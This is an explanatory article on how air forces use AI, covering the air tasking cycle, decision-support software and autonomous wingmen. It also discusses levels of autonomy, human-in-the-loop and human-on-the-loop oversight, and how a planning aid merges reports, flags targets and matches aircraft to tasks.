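# AI decision support for air commanders and autonomous wingmen for pilots

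## Who decides what in an air operation

Military pilots rarely choose their own missions. A headquarters picks the targets, matches aircraft to them and writes the result into a daily order. Specialists at radar screens redirect the aircraft in flight. The pilot flies the mission and makes the decisions that nobody else is close enough to make. Air forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) in two forms. The first is decision-support systems, software in the headquarters that gathers and analyzes information and proposes options for a person to accept, change or reject. The second is autonomous wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that carry out tasks from a human in another aircraft or on the ground, without anyone flying them by remote control.

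A navigation app that offers three routes to the airport is a decision-support system. The driver can ignore its suggestions and still does the steering. A robot vacuum cleaner is closer to a wingman, because the owner chooses the room, starts the machine and leaves it to find its own way around the furniture. The driver has at least a chance to notice the app's mistake before turning, but the vacuum cleaner can drag spilled paint across the floor before its owner knows anything is wrong.

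Following one mission from the top down helps show where each machine fits. The United States publishes its procedures for air operations, and multinational commands have similar capabilities, though some names differ.

### From the commander's guidance to the daily order

A joint force commander runs the whole operation, on land, at sea and in the air, and hands the air part to an air component commander. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine publication *Command and Control* (2025) says that the air component commander usually holds two posts, heading the Air Force's own units in the theater and directing any aircraft the other services make available. The same officer typically also runs air defense and manages the use of the airspace.

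The air component commander mostly decides how to divide the available flying among tasks such as protecting ground troops, attacking airfields and reconnaissance. The commander recommends a split, and the joint force commander approves it. The air operations center, the headquarters that plans the air campaign, then assigns specific aircraft to specific places and times. The U.S. Air Force's manual for these centers, *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), gives each center five divisions: strategy, combat plans, combat operations, air mobility, and one for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

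In a hypothetical case, ground troops must cross a valley within the week, and an enemy radar and its missiles cover the sky above it. The joint force commander wants friendly aircraft to be able to operate over the valley by then.

The strategy division first drafts several courses of action (candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when), and the air component commander picks one or changes it. One plan could be to destroy the radar, and another to jam it for the two hours that matter. If the commander chooses to destroy it, the division writes that choice into a directive that lists objectives and tasks. The army, the navy and the other components then nominate targets that match the directive, and the radar becomes one of many nominations.

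The nominations then go to combat plans, where one team ranks them in a single list of targets. Another team builds the master air attack plan, which pairs targets with aircraft and weapons. A third turns the plan into the air tasking order, which lists what every unit will fly that day, and sends it out with an order on the use of airspace and special instructions. The plan now assigns four fighters to attack the radar at a set time, with a tanker to refuel them and a jamming aircraft in support.

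The cycle is often put at 72 hours, and the manual's figures add up to that. Combat plans does its work within the 48 hours before an order takes effect, and the order then runs for 24. But *The Tasking Cycle*, an older piece of U.S. Air Force doctrine, gave a range of 44 to 96 hours for developing an order alone. The current manual also has five orders in progress at any given time, in different stages of planning, execution and assessment. If a new order takes effect every day, each one must be in progress for about five days. The 72 hours therefore cover detailed planning and flying, but not the strategy work beforehand or the assessment of results afterward.

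The pace is slow because aircraft may have to come from distant airfields, and crews and machines need notice before they can go. The people in the center therefore have hours, sometimes days, for each decision, and they make many of these decisions at fixed points in a schedule of meetings that the military calls the battle rhythm. That is still little time for the amount of data involved. A commander in a crisis usually cannot sort through it personally, as the U.S. Air Force notes in its doctrine, so the staff has to reduce it to what the decision requires.

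### From the order to the cockpit

When the 24 hours begin, the combat operations division takes over and the air component commander steps back. The division monitors the day's operations and issues changes to the order. Under American doctrine, commanders should be heavily involved in planning but let subordinates decide on their behalf once aircraft are flying, on the reasoning that the people closest to the fight make the best tactical choices.

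Many of those choices fall to the battle manager, an officer or enlisted specialist who directs aircraft during a mission from a ground station or a command aircraft. The best-known command aircraft is the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS), a large jet with a radar mounted on top. Its crew warns pilots of threats, sends fighters against enemy aircraft, manages refueling and coordinates the search for downed crews. In the invented mission, two enemy fighters take off while the strike is on its way. The battle manager must decide whether to pull two of the four jets off the radar attack, call in a patrol from elsewhere, or turn everyone around.

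How far the battle manager may go depends on what the air component commander has delegated. The U.S. Air Force separates several authorities here. Whoever holds identification authority may declare an unknown radar track hostile. Commit authority is the right to send an aircraft against it, and engagement authority the right to approve the attack itself. The commander can keep these or pass some or all of them down to an AWACS crew or a ground control center. (Doctrine reserves the word "control" for authority of this kind, held by commanders. A crew that steers fighters toward a target is doing battle management, even though everyone in the trade says that it is "controlling" them.)

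For large missions, the tasking process also designates a mission commander to lead the flight from tactical planning to landing. The mission commander acts with the air component commander's authority for that mission only and does not command the units involved. This authority includes latitude over how to carry out the mission, such as which direction to approach the radar from, who goes in first, and what to do if the jamming aircraft breaks down.

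The individual pilot makes the many remaining decisions, such as whether the object on the screen is the radar from the briefing or a decoy, whether there is fuel for a second pass, and whether the rules permit a shot at that moment. Doctrine does not specify how quickly battle managers or pilots must decide, and describes the monitoring of operations only as "often real-time". Two jets flying at each other at 270 meters per second each, somewhat below the speed of sound, close a gap of 60 kilometers in under two minutes. In that time the pilot has to notice, judge and act while also flying the aircraft. A battle manager who sees the same jets on radar while they are farther apart has several minutes, but must divide that time among everything else on the scope.

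This path can also be shorter. During the Gulf War of 1991, the American air headquarters gave the 7440th Composite Wing three broad tasks in northern Iraq: attack the air bases there, tie down the ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The wing decided how to carry them out. Its staff wrote its own tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day, and the headquarters stepped in only occasionally. The U.S. Air Force now presents the case as a model for what it calls distributed control, in which a lower commander runs the whole cycle for an assigned operation. Distributed control is useful because a single large center is a target and its communications can fail. Centralized control through the air operations center remains the preferred method for now, partly because the lower headquarters lack the staff and equipment to run the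 cycle themselves. This shortage is one reason to want planning software, since a wing doing a theater headquarters' work with a fraction of its people needs the help more than the headquarters does.

### Where the two kinds of machine sit

Decision-support systems are useful to anyone on this path who has to choose among options with too much data and too little time, including strategists comparing courses of action, the targeting team ranking nominations and the battle manager looking for a fighter with enough fuel. An early example is Project Maven. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes it as software that detects, tags and traces objects in imagery so that analysts can decide what to look at first. The Maven Smart System, a later and much broader tool, grew out of it. For the mission over the valley, decision-support software might propose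 two pairings of aircraft and weapons against the radar. A planner who knows that one squadron is short of the weapon it would need picks the other pairing.

The autonomous wingman comes in at the end of the path. In the version the Atlantic Council outlines, usually called a "loyal wingman", a pilot assigns tasks to a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft, which can fly ahead of the crewed jet to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The U.S. Air Force is buying such aircraft under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Over the valley, the lead pilot might send one forward to find the radar, which may have moved since the planners last saw it. The aircraft then flies and searches by itself. If it searches the wrong hillside or strays over a second missile battery, its choice takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

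A decision-support system affects the enemy only through a person who adopts its output, while an autonomous wingman has effects of its own from the moment it takes on a task. A commander can therefore judge the software's finished output before acting on it. With a wingman, people have to exercise much of their judgment beforehand, when they word the task and set its limits, and any later decision has to reach a moving aircraft in time.

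### Teams and loops

Human-machine teaming is the usual umbrella term for both AI decision support and autonomous wingmen. The Atlantic Council divides a team into the humans, the machines, the interaction between them, and the interfaces (displays and controls) through which they interact. In its report, it argues that the Pentagon should stop using the term only for people with robots and include software that has no physical form, since most contact between people and AI is with such software. U.S. Air Force command doctrine treats human-machine teaming mainly as a way to speed up the commander's decisions and improve the data behind them, which is a description of decision support. The broad definition is reasonable, but readers of official documents still have to work out which kind of machine the writer means.

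A second set of terms describes the person's role while the machine works. *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, a prize-winning 2024 essay by Palmer, an Air Force lieutenant who had served in an air operations center, defines three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it decides and acts with no human involvement.

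Palmer illustrates the difference with a drone attack. A ground radar unit detects one drone and tells the air operations center. The identification authority checks it against set criteria, an aircraft commits, and the air component commander, who holds engagement authority, approves the engagement. This works for one drone, but when many are scattered across the theater, every engagement waits for the same person's approval. Existing doctrine lets the commander divide the theater into regions with their own air defense commanders, which helps until there are too many drones in each region as well. Palmer proposes letting the commander put engagement authority "on the loop", so that a machine approves engagements while the commander watches and overrides any that do not fit the intent. The change is announced by voice or in the special instructions.

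Palmer partly concedes a difficulty with the proposal, which is that it can be hard to determine how or when a person on the loop can intervene. The commander's attention was already the bottleneck. If the machine approves forty attacks in a minute, a commander who could not authorize that many probably cannot check them either, which makes the veto mostly nominal. The proposal is also not policy. The U.S. Air Force asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially over the use of force, but leaves open what "appropriate" means.

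Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, match the human's role to the time pressure. Both are retired French air force officers who work for Airbus on Europe's next combat air system, so they have a commercial interest in putting AI in cockpits. In their view, a well-staffed command center can keep its people in the loop because the pressure is lower and the staff knows the options. They argue that a fighter crew that takes on battle management cannot, and should instead supervise from on the loop, with the right to refuse. They would let machines act with nobody in the loop only in exceptional situations defined beforehand, such as missile defense, where events happen too fast for human judgment.

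Under Verney and Vinçotte's principle, whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on tempo, not rank. This seems to put people in the loop at headquarters and on the loop in cockpits, except when a headquarters decision becomes as hurried as one in a cockpit. That happens with Palmer's drones, where even the most senior air commander in the theater, working in the best-staffed room, goes on the loop. Decision-support software is not confined to headquarters either, since Verney and Vinçotte's cockpit includes a system that offers the crew battle management options.

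For these reasons, the "two levels" at which air forces use AI are best understood as levels of command at which people work with machines. At the upper level, staffs and battle managers direct many aircraft and mostly work with software that advises them. At the lower level, a pilot directs a few aircraft, some of which may be uncrewed. These levels don't correspond to steps on a single scale of autonomy. Such scales exist, but they would have to compare a program that drafts an entire day's attack plan but cannot launch anything with an aircraft that takes little of the wider war into account but can crash. A single machine can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. A wingman on its way to the valley may steer without human involvement, change its search area unless the pilot objects, and fire its missile only after a person approves the shot.

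## How autonomy is graded, and why one scale does not fit both

Engineers have put numbers on autonomy since the 1970s, and the scale they cite most often comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control submersibles from a distance, along with the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. An operator on a ship can't easily guide every movement of an arm on the ocean floor, so some of the work has to pass to a computer. The ten levels describe how much. This is a paraphrase of the tidier version that became standard after 2000:

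1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterward.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
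9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A human in the loop corresponds roughly to level 5 and a human on the loop to level 6. Software that proposes two pairings of aircraft and weapons against the radar in the valley is at level 3, or at level 4 if it recommends only one. A wingman that searches a hillside and reports as it goes is at level 7. If the same wingman keeps radio silence until it finds something important, it is at level 9, although it flies and searches as before.

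The list mixes several different things. The low levels concern how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern whether the person can stop the action, and most of the rest concern what the person is told about it. The numbers also only rank the levels, so level 8 is not twice as autonomous as level 4. And the scale does not cover work done before the software presents options. The planning software may have sorted through thousands of reports and set most of them aside before offering its two pairings, and none of that affects its level.

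### Four grades instead of one

Sheridan helped fix this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), written with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The paper divides a task into four functions and grades each one separately from low to high. The first is acquiring information, such as pointing a camera or pulling in reports. The second is analyzing it, such as estimating where the radar will be tonight. The third is selecting a decision, and the fourth is carrying it out. The ten-level scale remains useful mainly for the third.

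The table grades the two machines from the valley mission. Real products differ, so the grades are only illustrative.

| Function | Planning aid at headquarters | Wingman over the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: collects reports, imagery and aircraft status from many sources | High, within reach of its own sensors and data links |
| Analyzing information | High: estimates the radar's position and which squadrons could reach it | Medium to high: compares signals and images with known types of radar |
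| Selecting a decision | Medium to high: ranks pairings or drafts a whole plan, which a person may reject | High for route and sensor use, near zero for the choice of task |
| Carrying it out | Near zero: nothing happens until a person acts | High: flies, searches and jams within the task; a missile shot waits for approval |

The third row is the hardest to grade. An aid might draft a plan with several hundred pairings faster than anyone could read it, yet it stays at level 4 on the old scale because a planner can reject the plan. How much the aid decides in practice depends on what the planners do with the draft. It has narrowed their options if they rework half of the pairings, but it has effectively made the choice for them if they approve whatever it produces.

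The fourth row can change even if the algorithm stays the same. If an air operations center connects the "approve" button to the network that sends orders to the squadrons, the aid carries out part of its own recommendation after a single click.

The model's inventors meant it as a design tool. A designer picks a level for each function, works out how it would affect the person's workload, awareness and skills, and adjusts it. Next, the designer considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. But it's unclear how well the model predicts what people do outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that models of this family may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks and toward the problems that designers of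 real control systems face.

Single columns for autonomy are still common. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use one to rate ten concepts of human-machine teamwork from low to high. They rate human involvement in a separate column, and teams of humans and autonomous agents score high on both. For example, a pilot might have four highly autonomous wingmen and still have a great deal to do. The ten-level scale cannot represent this combination, because each step up reduces the person's role.

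### Scales made for aircraft

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard that lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. Its levels measure how much access the station has to the drone, rather than how much the drone decides. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* dates the standard's ratification to 2002 and lists five levels. At level 1 the station receives the drone's data secondhand, and at level 2 directly from the aircraft. Level 3 adds control of the camera or other payload. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft except for launch and recovery, which level 5 adds.

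These are levels of access, so a drone that somebody steers by joystick and a drone that plans its own route could both be at level 5. For the upper three levels, NATO assumes that someone other than the unit responsible for the drone is operating it or its payload. The agreement doesn't cover the operators' proficiency or the concept of operations, and NATO concedes that compliance alone does not achieve full interoperability.

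This kind of scale is still useful for wingmen, because a ground crew may launch an aircraft that a pilot takes over in the air. A pilot who receives only the wingman's radar picture has level 2 access, and one who can also redirect the radar has level 3. The ten-level scale can't be used to record this difference, because it was designed for one person and one computer.

The British PACT scheme (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) grades permission. Researchers devised it for computer assistants in fast jets, and its six settings have names from military usage:

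- *Under command*: the pilot does the task alone.
- *At call*: the computer gives advice on request.
- *Advisory*: it gives advice without a request.
- *In support*: it acts once the pilot authorizes the action.
- *Direct support*: it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
- *Automatic*: it acts by itself, and the pilot can interrupt.

The pilot chooses a setting for each task, before takeoff or during the flight. One jet might have its defensive flares on automatic, its navigation on direct support and its weapons under command at the same time.

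What a machine is permitted to do can also depend on the state of the person. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, start from research on fast-jet pilots who become disoriented or lose track of what is happening around them. They consider systems that monitor the pilot's behavior and bodily signals for signs of failing performance or incapacitation, and they propose flexible levels of autonomy for assisting the pilot. A system that only advises an alert pilot might need to fly the jet if the pilot loses consciousness.

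### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) calls on the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. A task force of the board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many military studies that defined such levels and concluded that the levels did more harm than good.

It first argues that the armed services misread Sheridan's levels, which gave people a vocabulary for how a human and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. The services had turned the levels into roadmaps, with each higher level a milestone for developers to reach. This assumes that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, and that a level means handing a complete task to the computer. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and each can have its own division of labor between human and computer.

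According to the board, the roadmaps led designers to build functions for the next milestone when they should have asked what the crew and the machine needed to accomplish together. The resulting machines were brittle, working well in expected situations but breaking down in others, and people had to fill the gaps. The board's example is the drone fleet of the time. The original concept called for 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single patrol. This example only partly supports the objection, because the board itself blames the large crews on demands beyond the designed capacity, and a better grading scheme would not have removed those demands.

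Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed examining each design in three ways. The first is by echelon, or rank in the chain of command. A vehicle operator needs help with movement and sensors, a team leader with replanning and coordinating several vehicles, and a mission commander with assessing the situation and choosing among plans. The second is by phase of the mission, because automation has different uses during takeoff, cruising and the return home. The third is by five trade-offs, such as the one between executing a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits. The board found most autonomy at the lowest echelon. At the highest, staffs were still assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, a task the board considered well suited to planning software.

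Other researchers have tried to replace the fixed division of labor. In mixed initiative, which the computer scientist James Allen described in 1999, whichever party is better placed takes the next step. For example, the wingman begins jamming if it is closer to the radar, and the pilot takes over targeting if the fighter has the clearer picture. Allen described four levels of mixed initiative, from a machine that sends unrequested reports to one that negotiates over who does what. Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, begins with what the person and the machine need from each other. Each must be able to observe the other's state, predict what it will do next and influence what it does. The designer checks, task by task, whether the displays, messages and controls allow this.

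Both approaches require communication. If the enemy jams the data link, the pilot can't negotiate with the wingman. The aircraft then has to fall back on a list of roles fixed in advance, which is very close to a list of autonomy levels.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for studying control that shifts during a flight. Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter and must strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. The reference condition offers no assistance. In the "manual" condition the pilot can switch on a simple autopilot, and in the "dynamic" condition software recommends taking over altitude and heading, which the pilot accepts or rejects. Average mission performance was 64 percent without assistance, 81 percent in the manual condition and 89 percent in the dynamic condition. Missed strikes fell from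 33 percent to 12.5 and then 8 percent. Perceived workload also fell, but only from 14.4 to 12.6 on a 20-point scale.

These are averages from a pilot study, with no reported measure of how much individuals varied. The protocol lists the flights in the order reference, manual, dynamic, then repeats that order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The experiment does show how hard it is to avoid grading autonomy in levels. Paul and colleagues built the system to reallocate control as circumstances change, with coactive design as one of its methods. Yet they describe their three conditions as steps of increasing autonomy and arrange their recommendations by "Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control".

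Responsibility is a good reason to keep some version of autonomy levels. If a wingman jammed a friendly radar, an inquiry would have to establish whether the pilot ordered the jamming, had a chance to stop it, or had delegated it entirely. Investigators could tell at once from a recorded PACT setting, but they might not be able to from a log of constantly shifting initiative. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, discusses command separately from functional autonomy for a similar reason, which is that commanders receive responsibility and accountability together with their authority. Civil regulators have also kept levels. *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a British paper on the regulation of uncrewed aircraft, covers schemes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

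The board's objection is convincing against a single number for a whole aircraft. It is much weaker against a separate setting for each function and mission phase, because the board itself wanted designers to specify which functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer.

### The adviser and the wingman side by side

Grades for the four functions leave out much of what makes the two systems different to work with. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* contrasts a commander planning tomorrow's operation with a pilot avoiding a collision. BAE sells military autonomy, but the contrast is fair. The obvious difference is time. Planners have hours and battle managers have minutes, but the wingman's software has seconds or less to avoid a hillside, which is too little time for a pilot in another aircraft to approve each turn.

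Reversibility is less clear-cut. A missile usually can't be recalled once fired, but most of what a wingman does is not firing missiles, and a pilot who sees it turn toward the wrong hillside can send it back if the link works and there is enough fuel. A plan is easy to withdraw while it exists only on a screen, but it gets harder to change as people build on it. Once the tankers have their refueling times and the jamming crew has its route, moving the attack by an hour means redoing all of that. The Defense Science Board lists difficulty in revising a wrong plan among the unintended consequences of automated planning, under the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness.

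Planners and pilots also differ in how much of the machine's reasoning they can see. A planner at headquarters has time to open the reports behind a recommendation, if the software keeps them attached. A pilot gets a few symbols on a display. Visser therefore asks for clear displays of system status and logic, visible confidence indicators and repeated training flights, so that pilots learn how the aircraft behaves. However, a pilot can see what the wingman does, on radar or through the canopy. A planning aid's most important effect may be to leave a target off the list, which a planner will notice only if they already know it should be there.

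An adviser typically fails by producing a plausible proposal from stale or wrong data, which takes effect when someone accepts it without enough checking (automation bias). The error can pass through several offices and still look like ordinary staff work. A wingman typically fails when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee and follows its rules to a bad result. This kind of error is more likely to be abrupt. The Defense Science Board links more autonomous platforms to new ways of failing, including deaths from friendly fire, and cites a study of the Patriot air-defense missile system in the second Gulf War.

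The board disputes that even testing separates the two cleanly. It argues that artificial intelligence relies on the same programming styles and test methods whether hardware or software carries out the result, and that keeping vehicle autonomy apart from mission software leads engineers to reinvent what already exists. That is plausible for the components. The same kind of route-finding program could run in a headquarters and on a wingman, and engineers could test both with the same simulated maps.

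The finished systems still need different evidence. Testers can cheaply and safely give an adviser old data or an invented war and compare its plans with those of a human staff. But they cannot confirm which plan is better, because no one can fight the same campaign twice. A wingman must be tested in flight as well as in simulation. Flight tests are slow and expensive, but some of the results are easy to judge, such as whether the aircraft stayed inside its boundary.

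### Is the adviser less autonomous?

Whether an adviser is less autonomous than a wingman depends partly on the definition of autonomy. The common view is that it is, because a person decides whether to act on its output. The Defense Science Board has used two definitions. Its 2012 task force counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, including generating plans and analyzing imagery, so a planning aid easily qualifies. In its 2016 study, according to the software company Cougaar Software, the board described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity with the authority to act. A planning aid doesn't meet that definition because it only has the authority to propose.

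The second definition matches ordinary usage better, but it does not measure how much a machine affects the outcome. A simple model shows how much autonomy under this definition can differ from that effect. Let *N* be the number of choices a machine makes or proposes in a day, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that people catch in time. The number of errors that take effect is then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

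Suppose a targeting aid ranks 1,000 nominations a day and gets 2 percent wrong, and the staff catches three quarters of the mistakes. Five wrong rankings get through every day. Suppose also that a wingman flies once a day and commits a serious error on 2 percent of its flights, with nobody able to intervene. That is one error every 50 days on average. The targeting aid still causes 250 times as many mistakes, even though it has the same error rate and humans check its work.

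These numbers are invented, and there are good objections to the comparison. Many wrong rankings would only delay a strike by a day, while a serious error by a wingman could kill someone. For the totals to match, the wingman's errors would have to be 250 times as harmful on average, which is quite possible if most of the adviser's errors are trivial but much less likely if some put a hospital on the target list. The counting is also somewhat arbitrary, since a wingman makes thousands of small choices per flight. An air force that buys hundreds of wingmen with identical software may also get the same flaw in all of them, much as it would with a planning program that every headquarters uses.

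The calculation shows that an air force would need to measure *c*, the share of wrong rankings that users catch. In this example, two wrong rankings a day get past users if *c* is 90 percent and 20 do if it is zero, yet the machine's formal level is the same in both cases. An adviser whose users rarely catch its errors has nearly as much influence as a machine that acts on its own, and more occasions to exert it.

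Some aircraft also do both jobs. In one of Visser's hypothetical missions, MQ-28A Ghost Bat wingmen accompany F-35A fighters against enemy air defenses. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat recommends changing the formation and how the sensors are used. The mission commander weighs the proposal, sets limits and authorizes the wingmen to work out the detailed maneuvers themselves. The Ghost Bat switches from adviser to wingman when the commander approves, within a single exchange.

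In another of these missions, a Triton surveillance drone watches an archipelago and changes its own sensor priorities as ships appear. It does not fire weapons, and the mission commander decides whether to escalate to a strike. If so, a strike force receives a target that machines derived and a person validated. That person can reject a ship the Triton reported but cannot assess one it never observed.

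## How a decision aid turns data into options

Before a planning aid shows anyone an option, it merges reports about the same object, flags the objects worth acting on, matches aircraft to tasks, builds plans around those matches and ranks the plans. Separate programs often do these jobs, each starting from the previous one's output. If an early program puts a radar in the wrong place, the later ones can still produce an efficient plan for attacking the wrong location.

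### DART and the cargo problem

One of the first military successes for this kind of software was in logistics. In 1990 the United States began Desert Shield, the buildup of forces in Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Hedberg (2002) credits Ted Kral, a program manager at the research company BBN, with the idea of an AI system to help people plan the movement of personnel and equipment from Europe. The idea became the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which entered service in 1991.

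A deployment plan lists what has to move, from where to where, and by what date. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes functions for editing those lists, showing the movements on a map and entering the available aircraft, ships and ports. Simulations then estimate how the deployment would unfold, and graphs compare transport capacity with what the plan requires. A planner who sees that a port would receive more cargo than it can unload can reroute some of it and run the simulation again.

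Victor Reis, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, claimed that within a few months DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. His agency had sponsored DART, so he was judging its own success, but DART would have been good value even if it had saved only a fraction of that amount.

Cargo planning suits software because planners know most of the relevant facts, such as the weight of a tank and the capacity of a ship. In an air campaign, some of the most important facts are about an enemy who hides, moves and sets out decoys, so the software has to estimate the situation before it can plan.

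### The Transformational Model

The U.S. Air Force has tried to list all the decisions that such software could help with. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed the list, called the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, in 2022. It is a written breakdown of command work, not an AI model. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each of which describes one choice and the information a person needs to make it. The subfunctions fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management.

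Battle management has 13 subfunctions, including "parse orders and plans". Another, "perceive actionable entity", means working out what to do about an object and when. "Match effectors" means finding the aircraft or other assets that could produce the desired effect. "Generate battle courses of action" turns those matches into plans.

Zall's team wanted to describe the decisions a headquarters must make, regardless of its current routine. Officials said in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* that they could watch a headquarters and describe its process but couldn't tell whether the process was good. Software that copied a bad process might produce bad decisions faster. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, whose team was developing the model, said in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* that each subfunction was an opportunity for a microservice, a small program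 that does one job. He said the air tasking order was just one output of the planning part.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) lists five assumptions behind the battle management part. They are that no two things are in identical states at once, forces are unevenly distributed, the situation changes, information is incomplete and uncertain, and missions are difficult while resources are scarce. These assumptions are hard to dispute, but a program that treats every database entry as correct violates the assumption that information is uncertain.

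The laboratory uses "decision support" only for software that connects systems and displays information. It wants programs that help make the choice or automate it, and it calls these "decision advantage". In ordinary usage, both kinds of software are decision-support systems, as long as a person can still reject the output.

The Air Force still has to show that the model improves decisions in war. Zall told DefenseScoop in 2025 that he wasn't sure the model had completely transformed the modernization effort, though he thought experiments had shown the approach was technically feasible. Those experiments include the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams build tools for a subfunction and battle managers try them. The Department of Defense's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) describes plans for another sprint in July 2026.

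### Merging the records

In the first step, the software takes in radar tracks, images, intercepted signals, intelligence reports and status reports from friendly units. It has to decide which reports concern the same object and then combine them. The output should be a single record for each real object, with its identity, its position, the time of the last observation and a measure of uncertainty.

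Suppose a receiver on an aircraft picks up the enemy radar in the valley and places it 10 kilometers up the road, with a typical error of 1 kilometer. A satellite image puts it at 12 kilometers, with a typical error of 2. A standard method gives each estimate a weight of one divided by the square of its error, so the weights are 1 and 0.25. The combined position is (10 × 1 + 12 × 0.25) / 1.25, or 10.4 kilometers. Its typical error is 1 / √1.25, or about 0.9 kilometers, which is smaller than the error of either estimate.

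That gain is real only if both reports concern the same radar and their errors are independent. If there are two radars, at 10 and 12 kilometers, the software replaces them with a single one at 10.4 kilometers, where there is no radar. If the first report arrives again through another headquarters and the software counts it as new evidence, the stated error falls from 1 kilometer to 0.7, even though the copy adds no information. To catch either mistake, a planner needs to see the original reports and where they came from.

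Records also go out of date at different rates. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute said in the discussion with Clayton that a much larger position error is acceptable for a tank moving at 10 miles an hour than for a fast, agile aircraft. In five minutes the tank covers at most 1.3 kilometers, while a jet flying at 270 meters per second covers 81 kilometers. A five-minute-old record may still be good enough to send an aircraft to look for the tank, but it is useless for finding the jet.

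Clayton said in early 2024 that his team had broken battle management down into subfunctions but had not yet done the same for sensing and intelligence. The Air Force therefore began by modeling the decisions that rely on the merged picture, although the Mitchell Institute (2023) says the quality of those decisions depends directly on the picture's accuracy.

### Flagging objects of interest

The merged picture may contain thousands of objects, most of them irrelevant to the mission. An image detector assigns each object a label, such as "truck" or "missile launcher", and a confidence score. The software shows an analyst the objects that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real launchers.

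False alarms are a particular problem when the target is rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other vehicles will flag 18 launchers and about 100 ordinary vehicles, so only around 15 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The detector is still useful because looking at 118 vehicles is much easier than looking at 10,000, but anyone who treats the flagged list as a target list will be wrong about most of the vehicles on it.

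Coarse labels can hide errors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, gives an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish subclasses of objects, which sometimes came down to as few as three pixels, so it settled for two classes, people and vehicles. A detector can make fewer kinds of error with only two classes, but the label "person" doesn't distinguish a soldier from a child. Manson stresses that the example doesn't represent current algorithms, which she says began to improve when the United States used them to find Russian equipment for Ukraine in 2022.

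The "perceive actionable entity" subfunction involves more than recognizing an object. DefenseScoop describes it as determining whether an object should become a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's definition is broader and includes friendly units that need rescue, fuel or supplies. The software must work out which actions are possible, desirable and permissible, calculate the time window for each, and point out conflicts between them.

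For the valley, the output might be "radar off the air from 14:00 to 16:00, no weapons within 500 meters of the village". The laboratory calls such an entry a BattleEffect, meaning a desired change in some object, with its time window and limits. The entry conflicts with the intelligence staff's aims if they want the radar left on to record its signals. Even if the detector has identified the radar correctly, the entry can be wrong because the village boundary is out of date or the crossing has moved to the evening.

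### Matching aircraft to tasks

"Match effectors" compares these desired effects with the units, aircraft and weapons that might achieve them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), as posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, requests software that does this and produces a "partially ordered set" of matches, along with their uncertainties, gaps and conflicts.

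A partial order leaves some pairs of options unranked. One jet could reach the radar in 10 minutes with a 60 percent chance of success, and another in 30 minutes with an 80 percent chance. Neither is both faster and more likely to succeed, so the software can leave that choice to the battle manager. A third jet that needs 40 minutes and has a 50 percent chance ranks below both because it is slower and less likely to succeed.

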